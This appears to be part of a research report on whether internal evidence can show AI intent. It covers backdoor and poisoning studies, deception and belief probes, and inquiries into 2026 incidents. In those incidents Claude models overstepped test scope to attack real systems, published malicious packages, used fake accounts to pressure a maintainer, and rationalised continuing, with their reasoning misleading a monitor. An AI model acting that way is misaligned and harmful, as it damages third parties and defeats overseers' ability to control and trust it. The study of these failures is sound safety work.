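Which controls matter most depends on the claim. Someone who only reads activations doesn't need random steering directions, but does need a randomised network or, better, a clean model. For a steering experiment, it is essential to compare the result with those from unrelated directions, and at least 19 are needed to reach the 5% level. Some of these directions should be randomly generated, and others should come from contrasts between real sentences. Lasnier and colleagues' study of the Latin triggers combined several of these controls: matched fake triggers, random heads, and both insertion and removal.

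The easiest control is to repeat the test on new prompts. If an investigator tests all 1,024 heads of a Llama model on the same set of prompts at the 1% level, about ten will pass by chance even if no head has anything to do with the behaviour. Each of those ten would then have only a 1% chance of passing again on new prompts. If the incident left only one transcript, the investigator can write variations of the original situation, provided that the model still misbehaves in some of them.

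## Whether internal evidence can show intent

An investigator who applies these controls may find that a particular attention head makes a model write insecure code whenever a trigger appears. This shows how the behaviour arises inside the model, but not whether anyone intended it. The intent could belong to the attacker who planted the trigger, the user who typed it, the developer who trained the model or, some researchers would add, the model itself.

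### Whose intent

A model's activations depend only on its weights and its input, so they can reveal a person's intent only if that intent affected the weights or the input. Two users who type the same jailbreak produce the same activations, even if one wants to hurt somebody and the other tests safeguards professionally. The early signal that Kadali and Papalexakis interpret as adversarial intent shows at most that the text is the kind attackers write.

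A developer's intent is easier to find in documents than in a network's internals. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, notes that courts infer intent from objective evidence of purpose, and it treats the goal a system pursues as such evidence. A broad goal, such as its example "maximize user engagement at all costs", might point to recklessness or negligence rather than a specific intent to harm. An investigator would look for such a goal in the developer's files and training code.

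*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that legal responsibility follows a chain of human intentions, and that automation does not break the chain. In one of its examples, an operator disables a model's safety controls and asks only for a high score on a security benchmark, and the model hacks another company to get that score. The paper compares such cases to harm done by a child or a domesticated animal. If this argument is right, a court may not need to know what the model intended. A developer still needs to know, because a model that attacked unintentionally probably needs different retraining from one that meant to attack.

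### Deliberate poisoning or an accident

Suppose 50 film reviews that end in the word "random" enter a training set with the wrong label. An attacker may have put them there, or a faulty program may have mislabelled the reviews from one website. If training uses the same examples, order and random numbers in both cases, it produces identical weights and therefore identical attention patterns on every input. The attention patterns then cannot show whether the mislabelling was deliberate.

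An investigator may not know whether the training data contained anything unusual. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish planted backdoors from naturally occurring features. They then assume that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which gives them a detector with mathematical guarantees. But a feature's strength is not evidence of malicious intent. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* found natural counterparts to most known kinds of injected backdoor in models trained on clean data, including a downloaded language model.

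A model that looks normal doesn't prove that its developer was honest either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that leave a model looking exactly like an honestly trained one. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change any input so that the model misclassifies it. Proof that the training program ran as prescribed would not rule out a backdoor, because a dishonest trainer can tamper with the random numbers it uses.

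To establish deliberate poisoning, investigators need evidence from outside the model: which accounts uploaded the suspect training examples and when, whether the same people later tried the trigger, and what they wrote to each other. The trigger and response can also suggest intent. A long random string that makes a model send passwords to one address is hard to explain as an accident. A phrase like "Current year: 2025." is much less conclusive, and in the Jane Street challenge it was not the planted trigger. Internal analysis can help by recovering a trigger that investigators then search for in the training data and server logs.

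### Acting in order to bring something about

Whether a model has intentions of its own depends partly on what an intention is. In the account of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this and apply it to AI systems. In its simplest form, their condition for an agent that did $a$ to have intended outcome $o$ is that some alternative $a'$ satisfies

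$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \le \mathbb{E}[U(a' \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed})]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is the benefit that the agent expects on average.

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the payment is worth 100 to him and the garage 30, burning the garage gives him 70 and leaving it alone gives him 0. He intended to get the money, because if he were going to get it anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 100 and he would not burn it. He did not intend to destroy the car, because if it were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still burn it.

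People often act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, although none of these benefits alone would be enough. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed even without the gift, would make keeping the money just as good for her. That set doesn't include the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

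The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs. If a man driving to murder his uncle accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, he did not intend that death, even if the pedestrian turns out to be the uncle.

The answer can also depend on how the investigator describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before reaching five others. The person who diverted it intended only the collision if the causal model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, but intended the death if the model treats them as a single event. Someone investigating a cyberattack similarly has to choose whether to describe the act as "gained access to the server" or "broke into someone else's server".

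### Testing intent through behaviour

The definition suggests testing for intent by guaranteeing the outcome, or by stopping the action from leading to it, and seeing whether the agent still acts the same way. Ward and colleagues apply this test to an agent from the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent, it kept going to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

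Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", then varied the user's reply in the prompt. The model gave hints about a yellow fruit and stopped once the user had said "banana", but it kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The added sentence may have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

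Investigators could apply the test to the self-deleting code that Claude Mythos Preview wrote during one of its cover-ups. They could run the episode many times with a note saying that nobody compares the files afterwards. If the model mostly stopped writing the line that deletes the code, it probably wrote the line to avoid detection. If it kept writing the line, tidiness would be a better explanation. The note might also make the model suspect a test or infer that the user didn't mind what it did. Comparing activation readouts of evaluation awareness with and without the note would give some indication of whether the change had affected more than intended.

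This behavioural test can be run without activations. Testing the definition directly would require determining what the model expected each available action to lead to and how much it preferred each result. Ward and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree for an agent that always chooses the best action, however its environment changes, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit this description. The behavioural definition is also very permissive, since almost any system that adapts can count as having intent.

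### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

On this definition, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car, but he knew that he would. The law provides for such cases. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* uses the four grades of culpability in the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, and the car example can illustrate all of them.

| Grade | Bob and Alice's car | What activations would have to show about a model |
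|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He lights the fire to destroy the car | The outcome was a goal, and the goal led to the action |
| Knowledge | He wants only the money, but is practically certain the car will burn | The model expected the outcome when it acted |
| Recklessness | He realises the fire may well spread and lights it anyway | The model represented a serious risk and went ahead |
| Negligence | He never thinks of the car, though a careful person would have | Nothing, because the standard is what he should have known |

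The formal test identifies only an agent's purpose. Under it, a model that deletes a company's records to free up disk space, fully expecting the company to need them, would not count as intending the harm. Ward and colleagues accept this, and distinguish their definition of intent from indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what an agent wants.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes recklessness as the "conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A feature for danger that is active during an attack would be relevant, but it might reflect the risk of being caught, a danger mentioned in a document, or a risk that the model had considered and dismissed. The absence of such a feature would be only weak evidence that the model had overlooked the risk.

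Negligence is judged against an outside standard. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar point about blame. A doctor who has not read a drug's warnings may sincerely believe it is safe, but they would judge the doctor by the probabilities that someone who had read the warnings would assign. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds negligence hard to apply to the users of AI agents because the harm has to be foreseeable, though this may change as the risks become common knowledge.

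Internal evidence may reveal more about the developer's state of mind than the model's. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* counts a company as reckless if it runs an AI system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable. If a developer's probes flagged reward hacking for months and the developer released the model anyway, the alerts would be evidence of what the developer knew, regardless of what they indicated about the model's goals.

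### Intent as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires to something is a strategy for predicting its behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, adopt a version of this view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). They hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts what it does. Other philosophers require an internal structure that represents what the agent believes. Smith and colleagues think such a structure may be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary.

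They illustrate this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's moves, even if nothing inside the program represents a discovered attack and each one emerges from its search through possible moves. In the same way, a model could regularly conceal its mistakes without having a concealment feature. On this view, the absence of the feature would not show that the model lacked the intent, and a feature that was active once would be weak evidence of intent unless it helped predict what the model did in other situations.

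In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, inferred from a model's outputs and interpreted as its degree of belief, predicts how the model responds to new prompts. They conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. This supports attributing beliefs to current models in general, but it doesn't establish what a model believed during a particular attack.

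One incident shows very little of a model's pattern of behaviour. Smith and colleagues point out that any two of beliefs, desires and actions help to predict the third. If a hungry dog ignores a piece of meat, it probably hasn't noticed the meat, because we can be fairly sure that the dog wants to eat. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A model that attacked a server may have wanted to cause damage, or it may have wanted a high score and believed that the server was part of a game.

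### A probe for truth may not find belief

If researchers could read a model's beliefs directly, they would have more evidence about its intent. One approach is to train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, assuming it will detect what the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this approach on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), using statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects.

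Probes trained on the other subjects classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy, using activations from the last layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 17%, so the word evidently had some effect on these probes, but far too little. Training on all the original statements and 550 negated ones about companies raised accuracy only to 53%.

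Better training data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can confidently label as true or false. Such statements tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and similar to what textbooks contain. A probe that had learned any of these properties instead of truth would do just as well on the test data. But an investigator might not be able to use it to find out whether a model believed that a server was real, because no textbook answers that question.

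Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe so that the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should if the probe measures belief. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, the probes mostly learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The constraint is also too weak in principle to single out belief, because the probabilities that a statement is and is not "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

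Even a perfectly accurate probe might not measure belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but he believes the opposite and invests accordingly. A probe can likewise extract accurate information that the model contains but doesn't act on.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate, be coherent across logically related statements, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model. Testing the last criterion requires a controlled intervention. They do not rule out that language models have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

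### Deception detectors without labelled cases

A detector for deceptive intent needs testing on cases that researchers know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such cases do not yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Much apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without planning to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without considering what its owner will believe. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that supports the simpler explanation. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about models with backdoors, including the sleeper agents. A probe that detects a trigger almost perfectly may therefore have been tested only on a conditioned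 response.

Role-play causes a different problem, because a model playing a part can say false things without intending to deceive anyone, as an actor does. One benchmark tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and has the president ask about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that everything was secure, but its answer included stage directions about its posture and voice. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest. When the researchers showed the model prompts from the benchmark and asked who would write them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

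A prompt may sometimes change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very difficult to get it to drop the claim. They think it may have been honest about a belief that the prompt had given it. Researchers usually label lies by asking a model a question in a neutral setting and counting any different answer under pressure as a lie. This method would be unreliable if the prompt that applies the pressure also changes the model's belief.

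Researchers can instead label cases by the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but a detector validated this way may recognise only deception that the model writes out. In the AISI paper *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to avoid this limitation by training 13 models whose reasoning reveals a belief that their answers deny. One believes that every user is female. It used feminine endings when translating a user's diary-like sentence into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Because the belief affects an unrelated task, this is a more convincing example of deception than a memorised denial would be.

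Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, where guessing gives 0.5. When prompts told the original models to lie, the three detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were readable there.

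To confirm that a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test a detector only on lies that some other method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although a detector that picks up general misbehaviour may still be useful in an audit.

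### Logging what a model believes and wants

The philosopher Chalmers (2025) is more hopeful in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that researchers should aim to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that a server is real or wanting to break into it. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because "kill humans" and "don't kill humans" both contain the concepts "kill" and "humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or something the system is merely supposing.

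The concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview don't show intent on their own. A feature for avoiding suspicion could be active because the model is trying to avoid suspicion or because it expects someone else to.

Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log". For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller version would link each entry to the earlier ones that led to it. Such a log would come close to establishing the system's purpose and knowledge, since it would contain the system's goals and expectations and show how they led to the action.

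Chalmers has two reasons for thinking that it is possible to show intent from internal evidence. Researchers have nearly complete access to an AI system's computations, which nobody has to a human brain. Philosophers also have partial theories of what makes an internal state represent something. Many of these theories combine information (what the state correlates with) and use (what the state leads the system to do).

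In experiments on the board game Othello, researchers trained probes to read from a network's activations which squares held black or white pieces. They then changed the activations as though a piece had changed colour, and the network's moves suited the altered board. Other researchers went beyond fixed questions by detecting names and countries separately. They then worked out which belonged together to obtain propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

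Chalmers acknowledges that it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals. A probe for the location of a piece is trained on boards where the location is known, and a probe for a goal would likewise have to be trained on systems whose goals are known. NLA descriptions, which appeared later, are written in sentences and often seem to describe what the model wants. But training does not reward the verbaliser for accuracy, so when a model only mentions avoiding detection, the verbaliser may describe it as wanting to avoid detection.

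Chalmers argues that researchers can use broader notions of belief and desire that do not require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target. This answers the objection that AI systems cannot believe or want anything because they have no minds, but a goal in this sense is much less than what most people mean by intent.

### How much one readout is worth

Even an unreliable readout can be evidence, and the amount depends on two rates. Suppose a model attacked a server, and investigators want to know whether it doubted that the server was part of a simulation. If it did, the attack looks more like recklessness than an honest mistake. They have a readout that signals doubt in 20% of runs where the model doubts and 14% of runs where it does not. Before checking it, they consider doubt as likely as not. If the readout then signals doubt, the probability becomes

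$$P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.50}{0.20 \times 0.50 + 0.14 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.10}{0.17} \approx 0.59$$

Out of 200 such runs, half of them with doubt, the readout would signal doubt in 20 of the runs with doubt and 14 of the others. A signal would therefore raise the investigators' estimate of the probability of doubt only from 50% to 59%, or from 10% to about 14%. The absence of a signal would lower it only from 50% to 48%.

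The false-alarm rate matters most here. If the readout signalled doubt in only 1% of runs without it, the same signal would raise the probability from 50% to 95%. Investigators need to measure this rate in runs where a model attacks a server without any doubt, because the vocabulary of hacking and testing may set off the readout in many of them. The wrong baseline can easily produce a misleadingly high figure. In everyday conversations about recipes and holidays, for example, the readout might signal doubt about a simulation only once in 1,000 runs, which would appear to raise the probability to 99.5%.

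Several signals in the same transcript are not necessarily stronger evidence than one. Five independent signals would together raise the probability from 50% to 86%, but five descriptions by the same verbaliser are not independent and may add little to the first.

Investigators usually know neither rate. To measure them, they would need runs in which the model certainly doubted and runs in which it certainly did not, and Smith and colleagues say that such labelled cases are missing. Even 100 labelled runs of each kind would be too few to be sure that the signal was evidence of doubt at all, because the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way for the 20% rate and 7 for the 14% rate.

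Researchers could use runs in which the model writes down its doubts as labelled examples, but the readout may behave differently when the model has doubts and doesn't write them down. They could also add evidence that the server is real to the prompt in half of the runs, and measure how often the readout signals doubt with and without it. However, a model can process such evidence without doubting anything, so these rates could differ considerably from the ones in the calculation.

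## What internal evidence added to the 2026 cyber incident inquiries

In 2026 several AI models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, often while writing that their targets were simulated. Anthropic's inquiry into its own models combined the models' written reasoning, follow-up questions, edited transcripts and readings of activations. It is the fullest public test of what internal evidence adds to explaining an attack nobody had planned.

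### The incidents and the withdrawn claim

Developers often test models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models went beyond such exercises and got into real organisations' systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

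Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abort the task, and broke into a third party's machine when the abort command failed.

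When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". This claim was based on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

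AISI had been more cautious about a separate incident in its own tests. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI said in August that it did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

Anthropic now attributes the attacks to two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means pursuing the task even when this could cause harm and, unlike recklessness in law, does not require the model to have been aware of the risk.

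### The same evidence in and out of context

Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its incident. Anthropic showed each tool call's output separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly treated only three outputs (1%) as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

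Part of this gap comes from the method. The fresh copies had to answer the question, but the original model did not. The copies also judged each output without seeing the instructions, which had ruled out internet access. A model relying on those instructions could reasonably need a lot of evidence to conclude otherwise.

Suppose Mythos 5 was 99% sure it was in a simulation, and each output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent outputs, the odds would shift from 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation to 99 to 128, a 56% chance that the internet was real. The outputs were not independent, since one very elaborate simulation could have produced them all. But Mythos 5 never tested that possibility systematically, so Anthropic calls the model's assessment negligent as well as biased.

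Training may also have taught the model to expect simulations. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, which may bias its models towards assuming a situation is simulated whenever they are uncertain. This expectation would be a mistake, but the model could hold it even if it did not help with the task.

However, a fixed expectation does not explain how the model's answers changed. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, about 15% did.

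It then fell to almost zero after the first compaction, in which a model replaces its long transcript with a summary and works from that. It jumped to about 40% after the second. The fall over the first few hundred actions fits Anthropic's account of a model that justifies a course it has already chosen. The jump suggests the answers also depended heavily on how the latest summary described the situation.

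In some answers, Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. But promising privacy also implies that there is something to confess, and Anthropic found that the wording of its questions generally affected the answers.

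### Editing the transcript

A model's answers to follow-up questions about its actions may not reflect what caused them. Anthropic studied the causes by resampling, which meant editing the transcript before a chosen point, re-running the model from there and checking whether it still took the harmful action.

One of these points was action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as details of genuine security certificates, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. At an earlier point, where the model was still exploring, it acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of runs across all versions of the evidence, and the differences were not significant.

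If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought nothing was real, such a large increase in written doubt about this should have made it more cautious. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model can write that something might be real and still think a simulation is far more likely.

The behaviour did change when Anthropic added a more explicit line to a tool's output, stating that the address was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never continued with its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Whether the target was real therefore affected the model's behaviour, but only when the text was unambiguous. This fits a model that resolves every doubt in favour of its task better than one that disregards harm entirely. Alternatively, the model may have treated such an explicit line as an implied order to stop.

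Anthropic also inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of runs. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% when three turns did. With three turns, the model was reading a transcript in which it had already ignored the reminder three times, and it may have treated this as a precedent. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

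The same technique led to a different explanation for Opus 4.7, which had recognised in its reasoning that the company was real.

| Edit to Opus 4.7's transcript | Runs with any action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

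Evidence that the situation was real barely changed the model's behaviour, but evidence about permission changed it a lot. With the notice in place, nearly all the remaining actions only read information. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Anthropic reports no activation readings for this incident, and it is hard to see what they would have added to the table.

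In one transcript, the research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs, so the single transcript had given too reassuring an impression. The model backed off every time its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real, and never when that statement called the situation simulated.

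Anthropic also tried adding an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. With this instruction, when the model had just discovered that its original target was gone, it always gave up within four turns. So the lack of a permitted way out was probably one cause of the attack.

All these interventions changed the text the model read. Anthropic reports no activation patching or steering on the incident transcripts, so nobody has tested whether any internal state it found there helped cause an attack. Resampling is also limited because another Claude model had to imitate the outside systems' replies in the longer runs, and every run carried over the behaviour from before the chosen point.

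### Readings of the activations

The experiments on text do not show whether Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic looked for such doubts with the template lens, which scores an activation for single words, and with NLAs, which describe an activation in sentences.

| Reading | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens: words such as "probably" in sentences that call the setting simulated (Mythos 5) | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
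| NLA: "this is real" at actions that call the setting simulated (Mythos 5) | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| NLA: rationalisation in answers that deny real harm (Mythos 5) | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
| NLA: rationalisation in answers that reject attacking real targets but continue the task (research model) | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers that accept the targets are real and stop |

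The template lens result is the only one with a numerical baseline, and the difference is small. At the control's rate, about 70% of the signals would have appeared anyway. The rest need not reflect doubt about the simulation. When Mythos 5 called something simulated, it was sometimes guessing how the simulation worked. For example, it reasoned that a simulated payment service might have a button for test payments. A model could be uncertain about the button without doubting that the service was fake.

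For the second reading, Anthropic counted only actions where the surrounding text did not contain the word "real" or any doubt about the setting, so the NLA was not just repeating what the model had written. In one example, the model wrote about a "simulated internet" while the NLA described the network as real. Other examples are more ambiguous. The description "a real Stripe Checkout page loaded" could mean that the page belonged to Stripe, or only that a working page had appeared instead of an error.

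The more serious gap is the lack of a baseline from simulated runs. If NLAs also described things as real at 19% of such actions when a model was in an actual simulation, the 44 cases would not be evidence of hidden doubt. Anthropic had suitable runs for this comparison, because it later built simulated versions of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, and in most of those it treated the whole environment as simulated, this time correctly. Anthropic did not analyse these simulated runs as extensively.

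Anthropic used a stricter rule for the third reading. It generated five NLA descriptions for each activation and counted an answer only if at least three of the five sets contained ten or more tokens with signs of rationalisation. This removes many random errors. If each set had a 10% chance of meeting the ten-token threshold by accident for a harmless answer, and the sets were independent, about 0.9% of harmless answers would be counted. If the chance were 20%, however, 5.8% would be counted, which is more than the 4% that Anthropic found. The sets are also not independent, since one verbaliser writes them all.

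Anthropic also gives a benign explanation. According to one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". In that answer, the model was arguing that its setting was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards. The description may therefore be an accurate summary of the text, and the model may have had no hidden motive.

Anthropic looked for a baseline for the research model. It asked the model 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 answers the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of these it continued its task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 contained a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic then examined answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop, and found no reliable signal in them.

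The value of this comparison depends on the size of the second group, which Anthropic doesn't give. If the group contained only the 15 answers left over from the 225, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signals in it even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 62 answers. The two groups also differ in their text, since an answer in which the model stops doesn't need an argument for continuing. A better control would be answers in which a model argues sincerely and correctly that it is in a simulation.

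The research model's original transcript contained one consistent rationalisation signal. It appeared when the model had established that its internet access was real but was still constructing reasons to carry on. Otherwise, Anthropic found no internal evidence that the model had withheld doubts or secretly believed that its environment was real. This lack of evidence makes it somewhat more likely that the model made an honest, if biased, mistake, although nobody knows how often the tools miss a hidden doubt.

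### Why Anthropic gave more weight to the text

Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself, and concludes that its tools "weakly suggest" a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state. The finding of biased reasoning would stand without this evidence, because the comparison of evidence in and out of context, the changing answers and the resampling all support it. The internal evidence adds a reason to suspect that some of the model's statements were insincere as well as badly reasoned, though Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

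Anthropic trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It was less certain about resampling and interpretability, whose results depend on details of the set-up and are more open to interpretation. This is a sensible reason to be cautious about new tools, but researchers' experience interpreting text does not make the text more truthful. The July claim relied on the same kind of text and turned out to be too strong.

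A model's written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Evidence that does not depend on the model's account of itself is valuable, but here the record of the model's actions already provided some, with far less work than reading activations.

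### The separate incident at AISI

AISI's own incident happened in July 2026 during another capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic's incidents resulted from a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

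Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The phrase describes how the model treated the maintainer, which is clear from its actions, but leaves open whether the model was also dishonest in its own reasoning.

AISI's investigation appeared in October alongside Anthropic's. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model continued from after a compaction. They replaced the word "personas", which the original summary had used for real people, with neutral wording. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. With each version, they either let the model continue in a simulated copy of the incident or asked it about the maintainer.

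Once the long summary included about four of AISI's clarifications, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued attacking in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. In Anthropic's experiment, a single unambiguous line had always stopped the original route. That line was in the most recent tool output, whereas AISI's clarifications were in the summary, after which the model had up to 50 turns to act. This difference would be expected if recent text has the most influence, as it did with the scope reminders.

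Järviniemi and colleagues also found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

They conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in motivated reasoning, which closely resembles what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

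All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which they take as evidence of a motive. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer was real and the researchers may have overlooked bad arguments for that true conclusion more easily.

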